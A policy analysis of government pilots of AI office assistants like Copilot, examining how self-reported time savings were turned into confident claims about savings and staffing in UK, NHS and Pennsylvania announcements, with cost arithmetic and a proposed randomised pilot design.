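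Even a gain that fades can be worth paying for. The Treasury calculated that a mid-level official needed to move only about 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value work to cover the cost of a licence. An official who saved 26 minutes a day, or 130 a week, could lose nine-tenths of that saving and still cover the cost if she spent the remaining time on high-value work. One Treasury official said that Copilot had cut a comparison of three suppliers' quotes from six or seven hours to less than one, including the time spent checking its work. Saving that much time on one task would cover the licence for about six months.

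Early enthusiasm also didn't always last at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. For *A Qualitative Study of User Perception of M365 AI Copilot*, Bano, Zowghi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 people about the agency's six-month trial of Copilot in 2024. The interviewees' experiences were mixed by the end, although some still found Copilot useful for tasks such as improving their emails.

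### Why early figures may be too low

Pilots can also end before people have learned to use the tool well. A Microsoft representative told the Treasury that this could take up to 12 weeks, nearly the whole length of the Treasury's trial. Microsoft sells the licences, so it has a reason to recommend patience, but the rise in the share of staff who felt competent gives the claim some support. Treasury staff had received only an onboarding session and basic online training, and they kept asking for help more specific to their jobs.

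Learning to use an AI tool may take longer than a pilot allows, or help less than people hope. The programmers in METR's early-2025 trial showed no clear improvement during their first 30 to 50 hours with a new AI coding tool. People can also feel competent with a tool without saving time.

The largest gains may come only when whole teams change how they work. Time in meetings didn't fall in Microsoft's randomised trial, where the typical licence holder had only one close colleague who also had Copilot. If everyone on a team trusted the automatic notes, the team might let half its members skip a meeting. However, Dillon and colleagues saw few differences in working patterns between people with more licensed colleagues and people with fewer, so handing out more licences may not be enough.

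Employers seem to influence whether people keep using a tool. At the company with the lowest use, the average licence holder used Copilot in 6% of weeks, compared with 75% at the company with the highest. People's employer explained about 26% of the variation in use, while their work patterns before the trial explained only about 12%. Dillon and colleagues couldn't see what the companies did differently, but they suggest that training and management may have mattered. If so, a fall in use after the first month is partly a management problem that a department may be able to prevent.

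The tools also improve. Microsoft released 60 updates to Copilot between the start of Australia's trial and its evaluation, and agencies installed them at different times or not at all. The Treasury's staff complained that Copilot couldn't work across several programs at once and handled complex tasks badly. Better software could remove some of their reasons for giving up on Copilot, although they also blamed the department's security restrictions.

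Staff may also stop using one AI tool because they prefer another. In Australia's final survey, 16% of respondents used other AI products for work, and 44% of them said these products met their needs better than Copilot. Copilot use can therefore fall even as overall AI use rises.

None of these trials followed staff for a full year after they got a licence. A longer trial helps only if researchers measure its effects more than once. The Department for Work and Pensions ran its Copilot trial for six months but surveyed licence holders only once, so it can't tell whether their gains were rising or falling. The Treasury was better placed to find out because it let participants keep their licences when its trial ended. It could survey the same people again and use Microsoft's logs to see whether those who didn't reply had stopped using Copilot.

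## Does time saved turn into more or better public services?

An official can save time every day for years without improving the service her department provides. A minute she reports saving helps the public only if:

- she really saved it
- nobody loses it again by checking or correcting her work later
- it comes in a block long enough to use
- she spends it on something useful
- the next stage of the process can handle any extra work she produces.

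The table follows the 26 minutes a day from the UK's cross-government Copilot trial through these steps, using invented shares.

| Step | Share that survives (invented) | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in the survey | – | 26.0 |
| Really saved | 70% | 18.2 |
| Not lost to later checking or correction | 80% | 14.6 |
| In usable blocks | 60% | 8.7 |
| Spent on useful work | 80% | 7.0 |
| Absorbed by the next stage | 50% | 3.5 |

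Each of the five steps removes no more than half of the remaining time saved, but together they leave only 13%. That is 3.5 minutes, or about 0.8% of a UK civil servant's working day. Because the shares multiply, the gain would double to 7 minutes if the next stage could handle all the extra work.

The benefit can also be *larger* than the minutes saved. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an official sends 20 letters a day telling people whether they will receive a benefit. An assistant saves her 26 minutes, and she spends all of it making the letters clearer. She still sends only 20. But six recipients a day used to ring the helpline because they couldn't understand their letter, and now only two do. If each call takes a helpline worker 15 minutes, the helpline saves

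$$4 \times 15 = 60 \text{ minutes},$$

more than twice the saving that the official reports. The four people who no longer need to ring also save their own time. A survey of licence holders would miss both benefits.

### What staff did with the time

The Government Digital Service couldn't find out how staff had used their 26 minutes. The Department for Work and Pensions did ask its Copilot users, and 89% of the 1,541 who answered said they had spent saved time on other work tasks. About 60% said they had used it to improve the quality of their work or to plan ahead.

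Respondents could choose several answers and weren't asked how many minutes they spent on each use. Someone who spent five minutes on another task and 25 on a break could tick the same box as someone who spent all 30 on the task. So the 89% figure doesn't mean that 89% of the saved time went into other work.

The interviews give a better idea of what the other work was. One official could now get to projects that were important but not urgent. Others supported senior leaders, took on new responsibilities, or took breaks they used to skip. The projects sound like a real gain for the department. Users judged the new tasks more valuable than the old ones, but the department didn't ask the people who received the work whether they agreed.

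Danish workers gave similar answers. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) describes a survey in which 85% of chatbot users said they had moved saved time to other job tasks, and fewer than 10% said they had taken more breaks or leisure. Only about 30% said they had spent more time on the tasks that AI had sped up. If officials behave the same way, a department that counts emails to measure the benefit of writing them faster will miss most of it.

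### When the next stage can't keep up

Suppose a council has a backlog of planning applications. Its planning officers write 40 reports a week, and its lawyers, who have to check every report, can manage 42. An AI assistant then lets the officers write 50 reports a week. The council can decide only 42 applications a week, so its output rises by 5% rather than 25%, and the number of reports waiting for a legal check grows by eight every week.

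Applicants are no worse off, because their applications would otherwise have waited with the planning officers, but they get little of the benefit. The council would help applicants more by hiring another lawyer, or by giving the lawyers an assistant, than by making the officers even faster.

Similarly, software developers studied by Demirer and colleagues made 180% more changes to their code when using AI agents that work on their own, but released only 30% more software. When AI speeds up one stage of the work, the bottleneck can move to a later one, such as testing or checking.

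### Work passed on to colleagues

An official can also save time by leaving a colleague to fix her work, and never learn how long the corrections took.

*AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Rosen Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,150 US desk workers about AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful. Forty percent had received some in the previous month, and they estimated that each case took them nearly two hours to deal with. These estimates are also self-reported, so they deserve the same caution as reported gains. People may remember the worst cases best, and they can't always tell whether AI or a rushed colleague wrote a bad document.

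The Danish survey shows that AI can create work even for people who don't use it. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 4% of non-users had new work because of chatbots, as did 10% of teachers who had never used one. Most of the teachers' extra work was monitoring and responding to students' use of AI. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks that workers described involved reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance.

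Colleagues can also benefit. One official at the Department for Work and Pensions needed to ask colleagues for help less often, which saved their time as well as the official's own. A pilot that surveys only licence holders about their own time will miss both the extra work and the time saved for everyone else.

### How do statisticians value a service that nobody buys?

If a bakery uses AI and sells 5% more bread with the same staff and ingredients, its accounts will show the gain. Governments provide most services free or below cost, so no price shows how much people value a benefit decision or a year of school.

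For a long time, national statisticians assumed that the value of public output equalled the cost of producing it. Under that assumption, measured productivity can never change. If a department used AI to do the same work with 95 people instead of 100, its inputs would fall by about 5%, and statisticians would record a 5% fall in output and no change in productivity.

The UK's Office for National Statistics began to replace this method in the late 1990s, and a government-commissioned review by the economist Tony Atkinson set out principles for better measures in 2005. For services such as health and education, statisticians now count activities, such as operations or pupils taught, and give more weight to those that cost more. In simplified form,

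$$\text{output growth} = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, q_i^{\text{new}}}{\sum_i c_i\, q_i^{\text{old}}} - 1,$$

where $q_i$ is the number of times staff carry out activity $i$ and $c_i$ is what it cost each time in the starting year. Statisticians also adjust some services for quality, using information such as exam results or how many patients survive. For defence and some other services that the whole country shares, they still assume that output equals inputs.

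Suppose a benefits office decides 1,000 simple claims at £50 each and 100 appeals at £500 each. Under the formula, its output is £100,000. If AI helps it decide 1,100 simple claims, output rises by 5%, to £105,000. If the office instead uses AI to write clearer letters, and 20 people who would have appealed don't because they now understand why it turned them down, output falls by 10%, to £90,000, although the public is better served. Only a suitable quality adjustment would correct this.

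Policy advice is even harder to measure. A good briefing might stop a minister from making an expensive mistake, but nobody can count mistakes that were avoided. Many central-office staff do this kind of work, and even a large improvement in it might never appear in official productivity figures.

### Danish workers' pay and hours

The most thorough check of reported time savings against official records comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard invited 115,000 workers to each of two surveys, in late 2023 and late 2024, and about 25,000 answered each time. The workers were in 11 occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful, including teaching, office work, law and software development. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to monthly records of their pay, hours and occupation, so the researchers could compare how pay and hours changed for chatbot users and non-users after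 ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

The first version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) used records up to June 2024. Users reported saving 25 minutes on days when they used a chatbot, but most didn't use one every day. Their average saving was 2.8% of working hours, which would be about 12 minutes of a UK civil servant's day. It ranged from 0.6% for teachers whose schools didn't encourage chatbots to 6.8% for marketing professionals whose employers did.

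The researchers found that this saving had no detectable effect on users' pay or recorded hours, and they could rule out average effects larger than 1%. They estimated that only 3 to 7% of the productivity gain reached workers as higher pay.

The 2026 update extended the records to December 2024 and again found no effect, this time ruling out average changes larger than 2%. It found no effect on pay even among daily users or people who reported saving more than an hour a day. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots also changed no differently from those at other workplaces.

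The update also found that chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to. But the records showed that this gap existed before ChatGPT. A survey of pay in 2024 alone might have attributed the whole gap to AI.

The one change was that users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation. The pay of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than that of other employed workers, but too few switched to raise the average for all users. The researchers think chatbots may help people take on unfamiliar work, although people who have just changed jobs may also find chatbots especially useful.

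These results don't show that the saved time was wasted. A teacher who uses it to plan better lessons works the same hours for the same pay, and collective agreements largely set teachers' pay in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that employers mostly adjusted to AI by changing people's tasks. They also suggest that some workers may overestimate how much time they save, or accept easier work instead of higher pay.

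The study is more informative about cashable savings. If employers had cut users' paid hours by the full 2.8%, the researchers should have been able to detect it, though they could have missed smaller cuts. But a finance ministry that expects reported time savings to reduce its wage bill will find no support for that in the Danish records.

AI has improved since those records ended, and people now report larger savings. According to Human Progress, the median AI user in a 2026 survey of European workers reported saving three hours a week, or 7.7% of median working time. Nobody has yet linked savings of that size to pay and hours as the Danish researchers did.

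Studies comparing whole occupations have had mixed results. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings rose in occupations more exposed to AI, with little effect on unemployment. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that US employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. In Denmark, employment of early-career workers also fell in several exposed occupations, but their share of staff fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. A fall in employment across an occupation therefore doesn't by itself show that employers have used time saved by AI to cut staff.

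### What company executives report

Companies can at least measure their output by sales, but most executives say AI hasn't yet raised sales per employee. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had had no effect on that figure over the previous three years.

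The researchers counted a small gain or loss as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. The average effect was 0.29% over the three years. Executives expected a further 1.4% over the next three.

The 0.29% gain is also self-reported. If sales per employee rose by 2% and AI accounted for half a percentage point of that, an executive could easily miss it and answer "no impact". The survey is good evidence that few executives had noticed a large effect by early 2026, but weaker evidence that AI had no effect.

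Another survey shows how much the answer depends on the question. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 finance executives, who said that AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8% in 2025. The same executives also estimated AI's effects on their revenue and on their number of employees. The researchers subtracted one from the other:

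$$\text{implied productivity gain} = \text{revenue growth due to AI} - \text{employment growth due to AI}.$$

This gave only 0.6%, a third of what the executives had reported directly. The difference shows that people can report a productivity gain without seeing the extra revenue or lower staffing expected from it. It isn't a gap between perception and reality, because the 0.6% also relies on executives' judgement.

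Baslandze and colleagues think that the revenue may arrive later and that current sales may not yet reflect better quality. They point out that the implied gain for 2026 is 1.8%, about the same as the reported gain for 2025. That fits a one-year delay, but the 2026 figure was a forecast, and executives may have been too optimistic about both years. Comparing the forecast with what the same companies earned in 2026 would help settle the question.

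### Computers also took years to raise productivity

The missing gains might be late. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth had slowed after 1973 despite the spread of computing, but it picked up between 1995 and 2005 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity*).

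Economists call one explanation the *productivity J-curve*. A new technology with many uses, such as electricity or computing, often pays off only after organisations change how they operate. Factories, for example, gained much more from electric motors after rearranging their floors to suit them. During the change, staff spend time on training and new procedures. Statisticians count that time as an input but mostly don't count the improved way of working as an output, so measured productivity can stall or fall before it rises.

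Some of the Danish evidence fits this pattern. About 26% of the new AI-related tasks that workers described involved fitting chatbots into the workplace, for example by writing rules for their use. There may also be early signs of a rise in productivity. Rogelberg reports an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who helped develop the J-curve theory, that US productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025. Brynjolfsson attributes this to companies starting to benefit from their earlier investment in AI, but a country's productivity can rise in a single year for many other reasons.

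The J-curve is a good reason not to treat the Danish results from 2024 as final. The delay may be shorter this time, because AI has spread faster than computers did. But productivity can stay flat because a large gain is coming or because there will never be one, and a department can't use the theory to work out which applies to its own pilot. The theory also doesn't predict that the 26 minutes people reported saving will eventually become 26 minutes of useful work. The eventual gain could be much larger if the department redesigns a whole service, or close to zero if it changes only the software.

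A department can at least check whether it has made the changes that, according to the theory, must come first. If it has given everyone an AI assistant but still sends every briefing through one overloaded director, it has no reason yet to expect more briefings.

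## How do pilot figures reach policy, and when is it reasonable to act on them?

A pilot figure usually reaches policymakers through a press release or a speech, after several people have condensed the findings. Staff estimate how many minutes they saved, and someone summarising the results leaves out the word "estimate". Someone multiplies the minutes by the number of working days in a year and then by a headcount, and someone else converts the hours into pounds. Each step can look reasonable, but officials may end up planning around a financial saving that nobody measured.

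### How "reported" became "saved"

In its evaluation of the UK's Copilot trial, the Government Digital Service wrote in the conclusions that users had *reported* saving 26 minutes a day, but in the key findings that they *had saved* that time. Ministers used the firmer wording when they announced the result in June 2025 in *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*. They mentioned that the savings were self-reported only in the notes for journalists at the end. There they also described the figure as an average across all 20,000 participants, although only 7,115 had answered the survey.

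The press release mistakenly understated the saving as nearly two working weeks a year. The evaluation's figure was 13 working days, which is more than two and a half working weeks. Someone probably divided 13 by seven instead of five.

Ministers told the UK Parliament on the same day that the trial had used a "robust methodology", but also disclosed that 17% of users had noticed no clear saving. Darren Hardman, the head of Microsoft UK, went further in the company's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks*. He described the 26 minutes as less time on admin and "more time delivering what matters", but the evaluators could not find out how staff spent the time saved.

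Something similar happened with a trial of AI coding assistants, described in the Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025). The trial ran from November 2024 to February 2025. It made 2,500 licences available and distributed about 1,900, of which staff redeemed just over 1,250. Users reported saving an average of 56 minutes a day, or 28 working days a year. The UK government's *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year* turned this into a statement that the assistants "are saving" coders 28 days, and that more than 1,000 developers had been able to build more technology as a result.

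The evaluators had been more careful. *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* (Markson, 2025) reports their warning that people might have counted the same saving under several tasks or been too optimistic. They also hadn't tracked individuals from one survey to the next. Only 39% of participants thought their productivity would fall if they lost the tool, which is surprising if the average user was saving an eighth of the working day.

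The evaluators also said that the trial wouldn't influence procurement. Yet on the day the results came out, the Government Digital Service's *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (2025) told departments that the evidence would be the "backbone" of future business cases. These statements may be compatible, since a trial can encourage departments to buy an assistant without favouring either of the two suppliers it tested. But a business case puts a monetary value on the 56 minutes, so the people writing one especially need the evaluators' warnings.

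In Pennsylvania, the pilot's headline figure lost its qualifications as it was repeated, eventually including the words "per day". In an exit survey, participants estimated that they used ChatGPT for 35 minutes a day and saved 95. If they did all of that work in ChatGPT, it would have taken 130 minutes by hand, nearly four times as long. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania warned that the volunteers' experiences were not predictive for all its employees. The governor's office announcement, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Leads the Way in Responsible, Ethical Use of AI*, kept the word "reporting" but left out the warning. Carnegie Mellon University's *Shapiro Unveils AI Pilot Program Results at Carnegie Mellon* then stated that users had saved 95 minutes a day. By October 2026, McCue's *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report on Government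 Officials’ AI Use* (2026) described a saving of 95 minutes "when they utilized it", which a reader could take to mean 95 minutes each time.

### How the NHS got from 43 minutes to millions of hours

The largest rollout so far to cite a pilot figure is in England's National Health Service (NHS). In October 2025, the UK government's *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings* announced that Copilot could save staff 43 minutes a day or more, based on a pilot with more than 30,000 workers in 90 NHS organisations. The government equated this with five weeks a year per person. The saving comes to about 4.3 weeks over 225 working days, and reaches five only if staff save 43 minutes on all 260 weekdays, including their holidays.

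The government also said that a full rollout could save up to 400,000 hours a month. It didn't explain the total, but it did publish what look like the components:

| Use | Hours a month | What the number implies |
|---|---|---|
| Taking notes in meetings | 83,333 | 5 minutes for each of 1 million online meetings |
| Unspecified | 13,200 | – |
| Summarising email | 271,000 | 95 seconds for each of 10.3 million emails |
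| Total | 367,533 | |

The first number is exactly what a saving of five minutes per meeting would give, so the government may have multiplied an assumed saving by the number of meetings and emails in the whole NHS, without using the pilot's 43 minutes. But other calculations also give about 400,000 hours a month. The 30,000 pilot users would save about 403,000 hours a month at 43 minutes a day, and 100,000 users, the number the government used for its financial estimate, would save 400,000 at four hours a month each. The last two calculations imply very different savings per person, and the public can't tell which of these methods, if any, the government used.

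In the announcement, the NHS then converted the time saved into money, estimating that 100,000 users could bring "hundreds of millions of pounds" in yearly cost savings to spend on patient care. But saving time frees up money only if the NHS also pays for fewer hours.

The announcement gave readers little warning that the 43-minute figure was self-reported. Microsoft's Hardman called it "a reported 43 minutes", which was more careful than the government's wording. Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* (2025) stated explicitly that the figure was self-reported.

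Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?* later gave more reason for doubt. It reports that the magazine *Private Eye* used a freedom of information request to find that the 43 minutes came from only 86 case studies, or 69 in another part of the same evaluation. The participating organisations had nominated these cases as successes, and the evaluation was written by Accenture, a consultancy that sells help with installing Copilot. The evaluation also included lower estimates of 33 minutes a day and four hours a month, or about 13 minutes a working day. Office Watch thinks the tax authority's estimate of 12 minutes a day supports the lowest figure, although that estimate also relied on what staff reported. If these details are right, the headline number came from fewer than one in 300 participants, but this is a second-hand account of an unpublished evaluation, so they may be wrong.

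In June 2026, NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* announced Copilot for 505,000 staff and again cited the 43 minutes. It said the trial had shown that a full rollout could save millions of hours a month. Saving 43 minutes per working day for 505,000 people gives about 6.8 million hours a month. Nobody had run a new trial, and the total seems to have risen because the rollout covered more staff.

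NHS England's staffing estimate was far lower than a 43-minute daily saving would imply. The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* reported an internal estimate that the saving could free the equivalent of 3,600 full-time staff for direct patient care. Spread over 505,000 people, that is about three minutes a day each. A saving of 43 minutes each would equal more than 48,000 full-time staff. NHS England may have counted only certain clinical staff, or assumed that most of the saved time would go elsewhere. In either case, a workforce planner who relied on the 43-minute figure would expect about 13 times as much extra capacity for patients.

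### Where the £45 billion came from

The two UK civil service trials don't seem to have contributed to the figure of £45 billion in possible annual savings from technology. Announcements of both trials mentioned it, so a reader could easily assume that they supported it, but it first appeared in January 2025, more than four months before the Copilot results. Its source was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025), which, according to The Stack, the consultancy Bain & Co. delivered.

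Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* reported that a minister, Feryal Clark, explained the method in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Officials scaled up an earlier internal analysis of central government, the NHS and the police to the whole public sector. They attributed £36 billion a year to simpler and more automated work, £4 billion to cheaper online services, and £6 billion to less fraud and error. These add up to £46 billion rather than £45 billion, presumably because of rounding. Officials treated the £36 billion as a cautious estimate and put the upper limit at £72 billion. None of the government's published explanations mentions the Copilot or coding trials.

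The savings reported in the trials would also be far too small to support the £36 billion figure. The government equated the time Copilot saved among 20,000 people with 1,130 years of work. Assuming a civil servant costs a round £50,000 a year to employ, that time is worth about £57 million. At the same rate, more than 12 million people would have to use Copilot to produce £36 billion, about twice as many as the UK public sector employs. Most of the money would therefore have to come from redesigning or automating whole services.

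The description of the £45 billion also changed as ministers repeated it. The review described benefits that "full potential digitisation" could bring. On the day it was published, Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told Parliament that the failure to adopt new technology "costs the taxpayer £45 billion a year". But that April the government said only that a "sizable proportion" of the total should be cashable, according to Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). In a written answer in May, recorded in the same source, it confirmed that the total includes benefits that wouldn't release any cash. It added that the estimate showed the "value at stake" and wasn't meant to guide particular organisations.

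Treasury ministers were cautious about the £45 billion figure. When a member of Parliament asked why the 2025 Spending Review had left it out, Jones (2025), in *Public Sector*, called it a long-term estimate. He pointed instead to the requirement that every department find savings and efficiencies of at least 5% by 2028–29, which he didn't link to any AI pilot. Livermore (2025), in *Electronic Government*, didn't say whether official forecasts had included the figure, and left such judgements to the independent Office for Budget Responsibility.

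Laura Gilbert, a former head of the government's AI team, told the committee that the method behind the £45 billion estimate was "perfectly good" but the result was still "a guess". The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, objected that the estimate had no timetable and relied partly on extrapolation. In June 2026, the committee named hype as one of four barriers to digital government and gave the £45 billion as its example, according to Beyond the Vote's *Rewiring the state* (2026). The committee also recommended publishing a framework for judging whether digital spending works.

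The government had already promised something similar. In March 2025, it announced better outcome measures and "robust evaluation plans" for major digital programmes (Parallel Parliament, 2025). It may now be harder to hold anyone to that promise or to the £45 billion estimate, because the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, decided in summer 2026 to break up the department that published the estimate (Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*).

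### Why the cautions disappear

A weak figure can become a confident public claim without anyone being dishonest. A minister who has promised a more productive state needs examples, and has perhaps 30 seconds in an interview to give one. A project team may have spent a year persuading departments to take part, and its work could end if the result is disappointing. The evaluators know the figure's limits best, but they usually don't write the headline.

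Suppliers want customers they can cite as examples. OpenAI cited the Pennsylvania pilot when it announced a version of ChatGPT for governments, according to Spotlight PA (2025). Managers who have to nominate a case study will naturally pick one that went well. Staff who like the tool may want to keep it, but although they write the survey answers, they don't control how the resulting figures are used.

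Choosing the most impressive of several honest estimates also creates a bias. Suppose an evaluation produces three independent estimates of a true saving of 25 minutes. Each is right on average but typically misses by 10 minutes, because each comes from a small sample. If the errors follow a bell curve, the largest of the three will average

$$25 + 0.85 \times 10 = 33.5 \text{ minutes}.$$

A press officer who always picks the largest of three estimates will overstate the saving by about a third, even though each estimate is unbiased. Publishing all three would avoid the problem, but few headlines have room for them.

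### The case for acting anyway

Waiting for better evidence also has a downside. If an assistant really does free useful time, then every month without it, staff write fewer letters and see fewer patients than they could have. When the Copilot results came out, Alexander Iosad of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that supports wider government use of AI, argued for moving quickly from pilots to widespread use (in Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Copilot AI saves civil service hours of admin work*).

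Better evidence may also arrive too late, when departments are already choosing between newer tools. The 26-minute figure is based on software from late 2024, so it could be too high for that software and still too low for what a department can buy now. Gains measured in call centres and software companies make it unlikely that office assistants are useless for everyone.

The case is strongest when a department can change its mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant would either gain a department £5 million a year after costs or lose it £5 million a year, and that the department will know which after one year. If it has to commit for four years, it should buy only if the chance of success is above 50%. If it can cancel after the first year, it risks £5 million for a chance of gaining £20 million over the four years. It should then buy if the chance $p$ satisfies

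$$20p > 5(1 - p),$$

which means anything above 20%.

This works only if the department finds out whether the tool is helping and is willing to cancel it if it isn't. Both may be difficult. A second enthusiastic survey won't reveal a failure, and staff may by then have built their daily work around the product. The parliamentary committee named dependence on a few large suppliers, including Microsoft, as another of its four barriers.

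BMJ Group's *AI might help the NHS* objects to spending large sums on the basis of this kind of evidence. The NHS expects randomised trials before it adopts a new medicine widely, and the paper argues that spending on digital technology and AI should rest on evidence too. How strong that evidence should be depends on what happens if the figure is wrong. The comparison with medicines is persuasive for one of the tools the paper discusses, an AI system that would help decide what care patients need, because a mistake there could injure someone. It is less persuasive for a program that summarises meetings, which a hospital can switch off with little loss.

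### How many minutes pay for a licence?

A licence for an office assistant costs only a few minutes of staff time a day. The Next Web gives Copilot's price as $30 a month, or about £270 a year at an assumed exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound. Over 225 working days, that is £1.20 a day. An official who costs £50,000 a year and works 225 days of seven hours and 24 minutes costs almost exactly 50p a minute. The licence therefore pays for itself if it saves

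$$\frac{£1.20}{£0.50} = 2.4 \text{ minutes a day}.$$

The NHS may be paying less. Its contract, which includes other software, is worth about £120 million, according to The Next Web. That is £238 for each of the 505,000 staff. To cover it, each person would have to save 2.1 minutes a day if the contract lasts one year, or 0.7 minutes a day if it lasts three.

A department has other costs, though. A day's training takes 444 minutes, or about two minutes a day over the year. Central support at £65 a person adds another 0.6. Colleagues may have to correct mistakes that users missed, and some of the time saved will go on nothing useful. Written in minutes of staff time per working day, the saving $s$ that a user needs is

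$$s = \frac{\ell + t + c}{u},$$

where $\ell$ is the licence, $t$ is training and support, $c$ is the time colleagues spend on corrections, and $u$ is the share of saved time that goes to useful work. The table adds these one at a time. Everything except the licence price is an assumption, and a department should replace it with its own numbers.

| Costs included | Saving needed (minutes a day) |
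|---|---|
| Licence | 2.4 |
| Plus one day's training | 4.4 |
| Plus central support | 5.0 |
| Plus 3 minutes of colleagues' corrections | 8.0 |
| If half the saved time goes to useful work | 16.0 |

If licences were the only cost, the purchase would be worthwhile even if the UK's 26-minute figure were more than ten times too high, but with all costs included, it would not be worthwhile if the figure were more than about 1.6 times too high. The survey implied an average of only 9 to 21 minutes across all licence holders, so a department with these costs might gain or lose from giving everyone a licence.

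Rare mistakes can raise the cost. If one error a year among 1,000 users costs £100,000, the saving needed rises by nearly two minutes. But the 16-minute figure also leaves out some benefits, such as better writing or help for disabled staff. In the second year, nobody needs the initial training, so the saving needed falls to 12 minutes.

Training can cost nearly as much as the software. At the same staff cost, one day's training for all 505,000 NHS staff would take about £112 million worth of their time, on top of the £120 million contract. The 3,600 posts' worth of time in NHS England's estimate would be worth £180 million a year. The first-year costs would be higher than that if the contract lasts only a year, but lower if spread over three years.

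Pennsylvania's figures include more of the costs. The state paid $108,000 for licences, training and support, according to Spotlight PA, or about $617 for each of the 175 participants. At the same staff cost, each participant would have to save about four minutes a day over a full year to cover that amount, or about eight if the average participant had access for only half a year. A tenth of the reported 95 minutes would have been enough, not counting the time participants spent in training. The state's decision to look for a wider set of AI tools was therefore reasonable even if the volunteers had greatly overestimated their savings.

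### Decisions that can survive an overstatement

The same figure can justify buying software but be far too weak to justify cutting staff. Suppose a department of 10,000 people expects to gain 26 useful minutes per person per day. That is nearly 6% of the working day, or 586 full-time posts, worth about £29 million a year. The table shows what happens if the department only buys licences, and if it also removes the 586 posts in advance. Licences, training and support cost the equivalent of five minutes per person per day, as above.

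| Useful time actually gained (minutes a day) | Yearly result of buying licences | Work left undone if 586 posts have also gone |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | £23.6 million gain | None |
| 9 | £4.5 million gain | £19.1 million |
| 0 | £5.6 million loss | £29.3 million |

If the true gain is 9 minutes, the licences are still a good purchase, but the department has removed nearly three times as many posts as it can spare. It can cancel the licences at the end of the year, but replacing several hundred experienced officials would take much longer, and people claiming benefits would face delays in the meantime.

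Booking the savings in advance has the same weakness, even if nobody identifies specific posts to cut. If a finance ministry takes £29 million out of the department's budget, managers have to reduce spending by that amount, and minutes saved here and there by 10,000 staff don't do that. It is safer to leave the budget alone until a team has spent less on overtime or contractors while completing the same work to the same standard.

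Staff will also answer differently if they think their jobs depend on the survey. When Governor Josh Shapiro announced Pennsylvania's results, he promised that AI would "never replace our workers". A promise like that limits how much a government can save by cutting jobs, but makes it safer for an official to admit that a tool saves her an hour a day.

Many decisions lie between buying licences and cutting posts. A three-year contract with no right to cancel is much riskier than three one-year contracts at a slightly higher price. Training a few teams first is less risky than training everyone at once. Gilbert told the committee that some of the £45 billion in gains are easy and don't depend on replacing old computer systems, while many of the rest would take a year and a half of work to save 1%. A department can start with the easy gains on the basis of a survey, but it needs better evidence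 before it moves people off other projects to pursue the rest.

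## How could a pilot produce a figure that a budget can rest on?

A department can get better evidence than a survey provides if it gives out AI licences by lottery and uses its own records to compare the work of winners and losers. Benefits offices are well placed to do this because they already record when each claim arrives, who decides it, and whether the decision survives a review or an appeal.

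### One pilot, step by step

Suppose a benefits department has 6,000 caseworkers and may buy an AI assistant for all of them. This year it can afford 600 licences. (The department and its numbers are invented.) It could run the pilot like this:

1. Choose the outcome. The main measure is correctly decided claims per paid hour, with days to decision and successful appeals as secondary measures. Counting closed claims alone would reward haste. If licence holders close 44 claims a week and get 91% right, while other staff close 40 and get 95% right, the licence holders close 10% more claims but decide only about 5% more correctly.
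2. Take a baseline. Analysts pull each caseworker's results for the previous six months from the case system.
3. Hold a lottery. A computer picks 600 of the 6,000 caseworkers at random, and the other 5,400 join a waiting list. Because the draw includes everyone and not just volunteers, the result applies to the whole workforce in the budget. Staff who need the assistant because of a disability get it outside the lottery, and the analysts leave them out of both groups.
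4. Assign claims at random. If caseworkers choose their own claims, licence holders may take the ones AI handles best. The department should also check that nobody runs out of claims. In a short shared queue, faster staff leave less work for their colleagues, who then look slower than they are.
5. Grade quality blind. Experienced reviewers decide a random sample of claims again, without knowing who used AI.
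6. Fix the analysis in advance. Before handing out any licences, the department publishes its main outcome, the length of the trial and the calculation it will use. It then can't pick the most flattering of several results. It compares everyone who won the lottery with everyone who lost, including winners who never open the assistant, because it pays for their licences too.

If winners decide 5% more claims correctly per paid hour, the department could handle the same number of claims with about 4.8% fewer hours. It could start by cutting overtime, after checking that reviewers and appeals staff aren't spending more time on the winners' claims.

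### How many people does it take?

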